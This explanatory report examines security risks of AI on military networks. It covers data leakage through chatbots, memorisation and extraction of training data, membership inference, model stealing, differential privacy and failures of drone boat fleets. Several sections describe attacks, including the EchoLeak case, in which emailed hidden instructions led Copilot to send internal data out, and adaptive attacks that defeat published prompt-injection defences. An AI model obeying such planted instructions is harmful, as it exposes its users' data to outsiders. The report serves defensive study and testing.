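Attackers could also get in through flaws in vendors' code. Checking 600 possible flaws at an hour each would take one reviewer about 15 working weeks. According to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026), the Army's Project Gatekeeper will use AI to vet vendors' code in an isolated environment. The Army should test that AI on code with planted flaws, because if it misses a flaw, the result will look the same as for clean code. Vendors' model files need the same isolation, since they can carry malicious code. A scan for flaws also won't show whether an application asks for more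 data than it needs.

Finally, an official weighs the evidence and grants or refuses an approval to operate. This used to take up to a year, and Welch said that new NGC2 tools now get approval in days. CSET's *Outpaced* traces the usual delays to legal authorities, competing incentives and governance, and notes that more than a decade of reform has not solved them. Faster approval helps security because corrected software also arrives sooner. But an official who approves applications one at a time can miss what they reveal together. If 40 applications each add one table, there are 780 possible pairs of tables and 9,880 groups of three.

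### Why an AI answer loses its labels

An AI tool often searches under its own account. If that account can read everything, the sergeant can get the 1st Battalion's fuel figures by asking the tool instead of opening the table. Making the tool search with the permissions of whoever is asking prevents this. It does not help if the developers trained the model on restricted records, which the model may repeat without searching, or if an enemy's planted instructions misdirect the tool.

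The answer itself also needs a label. The tool may read 20 passages, each with its own label, and write one new sentence that has none. The obvious rule is to give the answer the highest classification among the passages. If 2 per cent of passages are secret and they are spread at random, the share of answers marked secret is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

or about a third, even when the secret passage had nothing to do with the answer. If the system saves those answers and later searches draw on them, the share keeps rising. Officers would soon find that they could not send routine summaries to people who needed them, and would be tempted to retype them without the label.

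The same rule marks the sentence "The 1st Battalion is probably leaving around 13 March" as unclassified, because all three tables were. It therefore releases this sensitive answer, even though it restricts many harmless ones.

Limiting a search to the data a user is permitted to see can also make its answers less accurate. Two commanders who ask the same question may get different answers because one of them cannot see certain reports. The tool could display a notice that it omitted reports, but in some cases even the notice would reveal too much.

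### Access rules that follow data into answers

Researchers could attach labels to the passages that shaped each sentence of an answer. One way to find these passages is to remove one at a time, regenerate the answer and check whether it changes. With 20 passages this takes 21 runs, which may be too slow on a vehicle's computer. The method also fails when two passages contain the same secret, because removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. Removing groups of passages would catch more of these cases but take more runs.

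The software would then have to check the label against everyone who receives the answer, not only the person who asked. The label would also have to stay attached when the text moves to another application, because a colonel may paste a summary into a briefing for allied officers.

Researchers could test the tool by planting invented secrets in a copy of the data layer and asking the same questions from accounts with different permissions. They should count both the secrets it leaks and the harmless answers it withholds, because a tool can avoid leaks by refusing every question. Even if 300 attempts produced no leaks, the true leak rate could be about 1 per cent, which is high for a system with thousands of users.

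### Classifying combinations automatically

No office can review thousands of combinations of tables by hand, so software would have to estimate which ones reveal a secret. The Army could start by listing facts it wants to protect, such as departure dates. It has past records of fuel, leave and repairs, and knows when units left. Researchers could use some years of these records to train a model that predicts departure dates from different sets of tables, then test it on later years. If a set of tables raises the chance of a correct guess above a chosen limit, the system would treat that set as classified.

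With a limit of 50 per cent, each table in the example could stay open on its own, but any two together would be restricted. The officers organising the move would still need all three. Others could get less precise data, such as fuel totals by brigade and month. The restriction must also apply to every battalion at all times, because if the software blocked the combination only for units about to leave, a refusal would reveal the departure.

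This method protects only the facts that someone thought to list, and two users could still combine what they can each see. The prediction model would also be valuable to an enemy, so the Army would have to guard it as closely as the plans.

The Army could measure the problem during the expansion to I Corps. It could give a red team an ordinary soldier's account and the AI tool, forbid hacking, and count how many planned movements the team can identify in advance. A second team, with the same account but no AI tool, would show how much of the risk comes from the AI and how much from the pooled data.

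## Language models on military networks: how they can leak data

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's chatbot service for about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini, Google's language model. Staff computers displayed a pop-up that day with the words "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Access controls on shared data limit which records a person may open. A chatbot adds other ways for information to leak, because users type facts into it, its model may retain training data, and it processes documents written by strangers.

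By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used the service and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. Other official counts don't fit these. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. On 23 September the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Michael probably meant everyone who had ever logged in, since a War Department (2026) release from late June put that total at just over 1.6 million. (The War Department is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

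Only about 80,000 people in the department used such tools before the launch. Michael said staff had not known where to find AI or what they could use it for, and that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that."

### The models and the data rules

ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Claude was supposed to be there too, but its maker, Anthropic, wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal.

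The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level. All three models on GenAI.mil are approved for Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 covers material up to secret and Level 7 covers more tightly restricted data. The War Department announced that eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on networks at those two levels. A senior official said at the conference Harper covered that the most advanced commercial models would also reach the top-secret network and special access programmes, whose secrets are open only to people on a named list.

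The Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* (2026) allows Marines to enter controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that law or policy still restricts. They may not enter classified information, health records or anything that identifies a person. The Navy also bans entering personal and health information, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation* describes a green banner on the site that reminds users what they can share.

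These rules are harder to follow than they look. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, and that ChatGPT could help with much of it. But personnel files rarely omit names, so a clerk who wants help with one must first remove every detail that identifies someone.

The rules also depend on documents being marked correctly. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice mentions high error rates and frequent overclassification. Overclassification keeps harmless documents out of the chatbot. If a secret document is marked too low, a user can upload it while following the rules. If one user in a thousand uploaded one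 forbidden document a month, the service would receive about 1,700 a month.

### Official material in unapproved tools

In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on their work computers for at least two days before the department blocked it. It is not known what they typed.

The clearest confirmed cases come from civilian government. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency that helps flood victims, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The agency said the spreadsheet held personal details of up to 3,000 people. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US federal cyber defence agency, had set off automatic warnings by putting contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. CISA said he had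 permission to use the tool for a short time, so if Politico's unnamed officials are right about the documents, an approved exception to the rules went wrong.

Blocking websites would not prevent every leak. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hotel company whose HR staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. Staff were already using the app, so a list of approved programs would not have revealed the change.

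Providing an approved chatbot is a sensible way to reduce these leaks, since people who have a convenient tool at work have less reason to paste a document into one at home. It is unclear how well this has worked, because the published figures count visits to GenAI.mil but not to public chatbots. The Pentagon could measure traffic from its networks to public chatbots before and after December 2025. That would miss use on personal phones, which an anonymous survey would have to cover.

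### What users type, and who keeps it

When a soldier asks a chatbot to shorten a supply plan, the text goes to a computer that runs the model. The computer's operator may delete the text after the model answers, keep it so the soldier can return to the conversation, or use it to train a later model. ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and does not train on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That rules out training but not storage, and the Marine Corps lists lasting chat histories among GenAI.mil's features.

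A stored chat history can reveal more than the documents it draws on, because it also records what the user wanted to know. Someone who read a planner's questions about ferry capacity, tides and hospital beds could guess the plan without seeing any orders.

Stored conversations can leak without anyone hacking the service, as happened with the consumer version of Grok. When users pressed "share", the service created a web page for the conversation that search engines could index. Many users presumably thought they were sending a link to one person. In August 2025 Forbes found that Google had listed more than 370,000 of these conversations.

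A provider may also keep data that users have deleted. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted conversations because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order lasted until September. It did not cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data at all, which is a good reason to buy on those terms. But those customers lose the saved histories that make a chatbot pleasant to use, and investigators lose the record they would need after an incident like the false report on the Chinese ship.

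DefenseScoop reported that some of GenAI.mil's first users wanted better answers about whether their queries were private. That question is still open on classified networks. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on those networks, including how vendors get access to customers' data, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. A vendor's engineer may need to see a failed query to repair the service. Researchers could look for ways to reproduce the fault with an artificial query of the same length and form, so that the engineer never reads the real one.

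### What a model remembers from training

If a passage appears many times in the training text, a language model can reduce its error by learning it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Someone who later types the opening of the passage may get the rest.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this on models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, the probability was above one half for passages that made up 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. This is a demanding test. To have an even chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row, a model must give each correct token an average probability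 of

0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986

or nearly 99 per cent.

Companies add filters to commercial chatbots to stop them reciting memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same book from four of these chatbots. Three were made by companies whose models are now on GenAI.mil. Without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77 per cent of the book nearly word for word and Grok 3 produced 70 per cent. GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent before it refused to continue. The companies have since replaced all of these models, but the spread in results suggests that a buyer should test each model for memorisation.

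Harry Potter is an extreme case because the web contains so many copies and quotations of it. A maintenance report that appears once in the training data is much less likely to leak. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Developers can therefore easily reduce the problem by deleting duplicates. This is harder with military writing, because a unit's name, base and commander may recur in hundreds of otherwise different reports, and software that looks for repeated passages will not remove them.

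An attacker may want only to find out whether a model was trained on a certain document, which is called membership inference. The same kind of attack could reveal whether a picture of a secret weapon was in a detector's training set. The attacker checks whether the language model predicts the document better than similar models that were not trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small models to run the strongest form of the attack, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for an attacker to rely on the answer for any single document.

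The result is reassuring for models trained in a single pass over a huge text, but it applies less to a finished model that a command trains for many rounds on 5,000 of its own reports. Each report has far more influence on that model, and everyone who can use it can try to extract reports they have no right to open. To test for this before release, the command could plant invented facts in the training files, some once and some 20 times, and have a red team try to recover them. If the team recovers even the facts planted once, real reports are at risk. It is usually safer to keep the reports out of training and let the chatbot search them with the user's own permissions.

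### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its user's question and the documents it has found as one stretch of text. Prompt injection works because the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's requests from sentences in a document that are worded like requests. The damage depends on what else the assistant can read and whether it can send information out.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It could then put internal information into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send that information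 to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it before the disclosure and said that no customers had been affected.

Filters that look for suspicious text help less than their makers have claimed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the defences had stopped almost every attack in their developers' published tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Armies should expect attackers to adapt in this way, since a foreign intelligence service has the resources to practise on a copy of a commercial product.

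Even a rare success is enough for a patient attacker. Suppose a planted instruction works 2 per cent of the time, and the assistant reads 100 planted documents over a month. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. Attempts that use the same wording tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower unless the attacker varied them.

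A user who only pastes a file into GenAI.mil risks little beyond that file and the surrounding conversation. But staff had also built hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by June 2026, and there are plans to connect it to Marine Corps data. GenAI.mil's first model could also search the web, which the War Department (2025) presented as a way to make answers reliable and reduce hallucinations. Web search probably does help, but it also means that the assistant reads pages anyone can write.

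Stolen information is harder to get out of a classified network with no link to the internet. But enemy text can still get in, because intelligence staff load captured documents and intercepted messages onto it. An instruction in one of them could make an AI assistant copy a restricted detail into a report that goes to people with a lower clearance.

Some researchers limit what bad instructions can do, instead of trying to make the model recognise them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the fuel report, summarise it, send the summary to Captain Lee". The second reads the untrusted documents but cannot take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks any step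 that would send it to someone who should not have it. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an assistant with no protection.

Losing seven tasks in a hundred seems an acceptable tradeoff for an assistant that reads enemy documents. The design does not protect the wording of the summary, because the second model may still base it on a lie in the fuel report. Someone must also write the rules about who may receive what, and busy staff might make them so loose that they block nothing.

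### Copying a model by asking it questions

An enemy with a copy of a language model can practice attacks on it, as with a stolen detector, and try to extract its training data.

One way to get a copy is to query the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Their method relies on a fact about how models choose words. A model's final step turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into a score for every word it knows:

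scores = W × h

where W is the last layer. A model may know 50,000 words, but if d is 1,024, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. By collecting a little more than 1,024 sets of scores, the researchers could work out d and then W, apart from a change of coordinates. OpenAI has since restricted the information that made this possible. The last layer is also a small part of a model, and no one has shown how to recover the whole of a large one like this.

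A more practical attack is distillation, in which the attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains his own model to give similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, which a keen customer might also send, so a limit on each account would not have stopped it. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter.

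GenAI.mil is a poor target for this, because users need a military identity card and a computer on the department's network. An enemy would find it easier to query the public version of the same model, but that version would lack anything the military added, such as training on its own reports.

### Copying a model by capturing the drone

A drone or a soldier's tablet that has to work without a network connection carries the whole language model. If the model file is not encrypted, anyone who recovers the device can copy it. Encryption protects the file while the device is off, but the processor must decrypt the parameters to use them, so the device must also store the key.

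The processor may also leak information while it runs. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024), of North Carolina State University, held a probe near a commercial Google chip for running AI on small devices and recorded its electromagnetic signals. From these they worked out the number, types and settings of a model's layers with 99.91 per cent accuracy, but they did not recover its parameters. An enemy who knew these details could train a substitute model on their own data and use it to design attacks like the printed panels that hide vehicles from detectors.

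Engineers can store the encryption key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the case, or have the drone delete the model when it loses its link for too long. False alarms can trigger either safeguard. For example, if the drone deletes its model after ten minutes without a link, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. It is safer to assume that the enemy will capture some drones and to keep secret reports out of the models they carry. A red team could test this by spending a month with a working drone to see what the team can learn about the model and its training data.

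### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what comes out of a computation. Take two sets of training data that are the same except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(data with the record) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data without it) is in S] + δ

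and the same holds with the two sets of data swapped. Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes in which the factor does not hold, and engineers usually keep it far below one in the number of records.

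The limit translates into what an attacker can learn. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a record was or was not in the training data, and δ is zero. However clever his attack, his certainty that the record was there cannot rise above

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is lower if the attacker started with more doubt. The last column gives the limit for an initial suspicion of 1 per cent.

| ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from a 1 per cent suspicion |
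|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

An attacker who starts from even odds still has real doubt at an ε of 1, but could become nearly certain at an ε of 8. A supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore promised very little. These figures are upper limits, and attackers using known methods usually learn much less. An ε of 8 may therefore still give useful protection in practice, though the formal guarantee doesn't ensure it.

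To train a language model with differential privacy, engineers calculate how each record would change the parameters, cap the size of that change and add random noise to the total. The model can still learn a pattern that occurs in millions of records, but the noise mostly hides a fact that occurs in only three. This protects a soldier's medical history, but it also makes the model less likely to learn useful facts that appear in few records, such as the range of a rare missile.

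Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much capability a model can lose when trained with differential privacy. It has a billion parameters, and Google trained it from scratch with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. It scored 68 per cent on a test of everyday physical reasoning, against about 74 for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and about 11 per cent on trivia questions, against about 40. Google likened its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google also gave it the openings of passages from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised the rest.

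The definition of a record matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. If an officer's name appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 20, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. An army could instead treat everything about one person or unit as a single record, but it would then have to add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee.

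The method also protects only training data, not stored conversations, files that an assistant looks up, or documents that a planted instruction tells the assistant to disclose. Its best military use is probably in models trained on personnel or medical records to find general patterns, such as which injuries follow a certain kind of exercise. Researchers could measure how the accuracy of such a model changes as ε falls from 8 to 1 on military datasets of realistic size, which commanders need to know to choose a value sensibly.

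### Large commercial models or small local ones

All four ways of leaking data look different if the military runs a smaller model on its own computers, or on the device itself.

| | Large model on a vendor's cloud | Small model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| What users type | Many users' conversations in one place, under a contract with the vendor | On the unit's own machines, where one loss affects fewer people |
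| Training data | Mostly public text chosen by the vendor | May include the unit's own reports |
| Hidden instructions | More damage if the assistant has wide access to files | Less reach, but perhaps a weaker defence |
| Copying | File hard to steal, though an enemy can imitate the model | File lost if the enemy captures the device |

A model's size limits where it can run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a rack of expensive processors.

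The companies that sell large models argue that these models are better at almost everything. The firms that joined GenAI.mil have a financial interest in this view, with contracts worth up to $200 million each, but it is broadly true for open-ended work. Pentagon officials who want quick adoption agree. Harper reports that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research, compared the department's new tools favourably with the "homebrew, bespoke models" that its laboratories had built. A single service also gives security staff one set of logs to watch and one place to install a repair, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

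EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells offline assistants to the military, took a small, free OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. In October 2025 it reported that the result equalled or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on nearly all of its tests of combat, medical, cyber and general military knowledge. The company wrote those tests, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The finding is still plausible for narrow questions that a manual can answer, and a unit that has lost its satellite link can't use the larger model anyway.

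Stanley wants smaller models for a different reason, which is that he worries the department will run out of computing capacity. He says models should be "the right size and scope and shape" for their use. He was talking about cost, but the same rule would reduce leaks, since a tool that only fills in travel forms doesn't need to search a planner's files.

Dependence on suppliers is also a risk, since Claude's removal showed that a dispute over terms can cause every user to lose a model at once. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that relying on a few companies gives the government less leverage when one of them performs badly or raises safety concerns. A military that owns a copy of a model can keep using it, but must find and fix its faults itself.

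A mix of large and small models looks best on this evidence. Routine unclassified work can go to large commercial models, under contracts that forbid the vendor from training on the data and limit how long it keeps them. Units that expect to lose their network connections or equipment need small models that weren't trained on secret data. The hard cases are in between, such as an intelligence office that needs a strong model to read thousands of secret reports. In such cases, the military should test both kinds on the same real tasks, with secrets and instructions planted in the files, and pay for the larger model only where it performs noticeably better without leaking more.

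### Civilians whose data the models process

GenAI.mil's ban on personal information protects the people in its users' files, most of whom are the department's own staff. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, use AI to identify people and follow their movements, contacts and opinions. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties organisation in New York, writes that the technology lets agencies piece together more personal data than ever. He adds that poor handling of context in languages other than English can lead them to mistake innocent people for threats.

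In March 2025, The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported, citing people who knew of the project, that Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had been building a language model from a very large collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The model was meant to work like a chatbot and answer questions about the people under surveillance. Most of those people were not suspected of anything. If the model memorised parts of their conversations, anyone who could use or steal it might be able to extract those parts. It could also hallucinate and attach a false statement to a real person's name.

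Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue more broadly in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models learn from text that includes a great deal of personal information, and that nobody can reliably keep that information from helping with surveillance and the selection of targets. The same models are also available to a country's enemies. They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI, and personal data, from commercial models altogether. Toh adds that the 2025 defence law requires a policy against stealing or tampering with training data, but does not address the danger that agencies or enemies could reconstruct personal data from a model.

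In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data. About 17 per cent of the responses they tested contained personal information that the model had memorised, such as names and contact details. OpenAI blocked their method, but the information was evidently in the model.

It is less clear how much this helps an enemy. Most of the personal information a commercial model has memorized was on the public web, where an enemy can search for it directly and with fewer mistakes. An enemy can also buy location data from brokers. Removing personal information from commercial models would therefore protect civilians only slightly as long as those sources remain available. The case for removing it is much stronger for models trained on private material, such as intercepted calls, because the model may be the only way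 an outsider could reach that material.

Differential privacy can help where an agency needs only general knowledge from private conversations, such as how people in one city speak Arabic. It cannot protect privacy in a tool meant to find individuals, because a model that hides every individual would be useless for that. For those tools, protection depends on which conversations the agency may collect, how soon it must delete them and whether someone outside the agency checks that it follows these rules. Anthropic tried to settle part of this with a contract clause against mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon did not accept the clause, which would not have covered people of other nationalities anyway.

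## Drone boats and software agents: failures when many systems act together

In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in a test when boats began rejecting their inputs and automatically idling. The boats ran Lattice, the Anduril software that is also part of the Army's new data layer. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

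The number of boats that stopped is unclear. Sherwood News, summarising the same report, says more than a dozen, while Anduril says several. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of repeated safety and security violations and wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned that people could die if nobody immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Both accounts could be right, since the crews could have dealt safely with a situation that should not have arisen.

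Nobody has reported enemy interference, so this was closest to an accuracy failure, although the fault may have been in ordinary code rather than a learned model. Unlike in the earlier cases, many machines failed together.

### Two more accidents that summer

On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a marina in California. The drone, a small, fast GARC made by BlackSea Technologies, ran autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomous mode, according to Manson's book on Project Maven, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

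In that mode, the software had to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, but a rope tied the drone to the towboat. The drone sped away and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his own boat into its path. The towboat's captain escaped without serious injury.

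The software could have passed a test in open water, where the 80-metre rule makes sense, without revealing that the rule is dangerous while a drone boat is under tow. The towboat's captain also had no way to take control of the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

In July a drone boat made by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August. One person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract with L3Harris worth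 nearly $20 million. L3Harris defended its product, and a spokesperson said the operator on the dock was not an employee.

### Is a failed test bad news?

Anduril replied that tests exist to find such faults. Chomsky writes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions, so problems should surface there. The company says it fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. It runs thousands of tests a year and admits that "we do fail … a lot". Two of its Altius drones also crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one from 8,000 feet, DroneXL reported.

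The reply makes a persuasive case for testing. The fault found off California meant a night of towing, but the boats could have been lost if it had first appeared in a war. A company that never reported a failed test would probably not be testing hard enough. However, the reply does not address the sailors' complaints about safety and about what the company had told them. It also leaves open whether a test with two boats, or a simulation, could have revealed the fault earlier.

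Anduril has since reported progress. In 2026 it and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai tested a 368-ton vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours. The companies said the trial included coordination between several vessels and emergency responses to system failures (The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*). They did not say which failures they tested. Responding to a failure that testers chose in advance is easier than responding to an unexpected one.

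### Why 30 boats can fail like one

Suppose each of 30 boats has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down on a mission, and the breakdowns are independent. On average 1.5 boats fail. The chance that all of them fail is

0.05^30 ≈ 10^−39

which is practically zero. Now add one software fault, present on every boat, with a 2 per cent chance of stopping the whole fleet. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, because a single cause defeats all the copies at once.

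| | Independent breakdowns only | With the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of boats lost | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Chance of losing more than 10 boats | about 1 in 9 million | 2 per cent |
| Chance of losing all 30 | practically zero | 2 per cent |

The shared fault barely changes the average failure rate per boat, so a report that gives only that rate would hide the danger. A single boat fails on about 7 per cent of its missions instead of 5. A tester who ran one boat 100 times could easily put the two extra failures down to chance.

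Adding boats does not protect against the shared fault either, although sending 30 boats on a mission that needs 20 gives ample protection against independent breakdowns. Launching all 30 together also counts as only one trial of the shared fault. The Navy would need to launch the fleet about 150 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

In practice a shared fault is rarely random. The software may fail every time it receives a certain message or a badly formatted map, and work correctly otherwise. The "2 per cent" then measures how often those conditions occur, and an enemy who discovers them can create them deliberately. The May test looks like a common-mode failure because so many boats behaved in the same way, but no cause has been published, so the fault could have been in the software, its settings or a command that every boat received.

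### What happens when the links go down

Boats in a group need to know where the others are. Suppose each tries to stay 80 metres from its neighbour and travels at 15 metres a second, or about 29 knots. If the engine of the boat in front stalls, the boat can normally report this, and an operator can redirect the rest. But if an enemy is jamming the radio, the boat behind has about five seconds to detect the stalled boat with its own sensors and avoid a collision.

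One boat's failure can also cut off others. If ten boats relay messages along a line and the fourth loses power, the six beyond it lose contact with the operator although nothing is wrong with them. The operator stops hearing from seven boats and cannot tell which one is broken, or whether the enemy has jammed them all.

Jamming can make many drones fail at once. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled. If each drone has a 12 per cent chance of hitting and the results are independent, 18 drones have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. If one jammer defeats all 18, sending more does not help. Ukraine's forces no longer have the Altius on the battlefield, according to Sherwood News' summary of the Journal's report. Anduril says it redesigned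 the Ghost and that the new version met performance standards in US government tests of electronic warfare.

Designers must decide in advance what a boat does when it loses contact. It can stop, return or carry on, and each has different effects when a whole fleet does it at once.

Stopping is the simplest response to lost communications, and it suits a lone boat in empty water. In a busy exercise, though, stopped boats become obstacles, and in a war the enemy can capture them. In September 2026 Iran claimed to have captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. A spokesman for Central Command said that the drone had malfunctioned and been "essentially dead in the water for more than a day" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). He said it carried no classified sonar or radar and had collected no sensitive data. Nobody has said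 that lost communications caused the malfunction, so the case shows only the risk of capture when a vehicle stops.

Returning to harbour saves the boats but sends them all towards one place, perhaps along one route, where they may collide or lead the enemy to the harbour. Returning also depends on navigation signals, which the enemy may be jamming too. Carrying on preserves the mission and is reasonable for a boat that maps the seabed, but an armed boat could attack after a ceasefire because it never received the order to stop.

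An enemy who learns that the boats stop after a minute without contact can halt the fleet by jamming it for slightly longer than a minute. A rule that combines several responses is harder to exploit. The boats could slow down immediately, keep trying to reconnect, and then move to separate waiting points that the operator assigned before launch. Armed boats could continue to navigate but lose permission to fire.

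### Software agents on military staffs

Software agents can also fail as a group. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Its agents will add to the hundreds of thousands that staff have already built on GenAI.mil.

Planning involves many connected tasks, so one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose a supply agent forecasts fuel from the planned movements, and a planning agent treats large fuel deliveries as a sign that commanders want a bigger operation. An error in the fuel forecast can then go round in a circle. If each agent passes on a share g of the error it receives, the error after n rounds is

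g^(2n) × the original error

After ten rounds, the error shrinks to 12 per cent of its original size if g is 0.9, but grows to 6.7 times its original size if g is 1.1. A tester who examined either agent alone would see little difference between 0.9 and 1.1 and might accept both values.

Many of these agents also run on the same few commercial models. If five agents share a model that misreads a certain kind of map, a commander learns no more from their agreement than from one agent's answer. The reviewers of the Minab target had a similar problem because they all relied on one record.

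### What groups of agents have done in civilian tests

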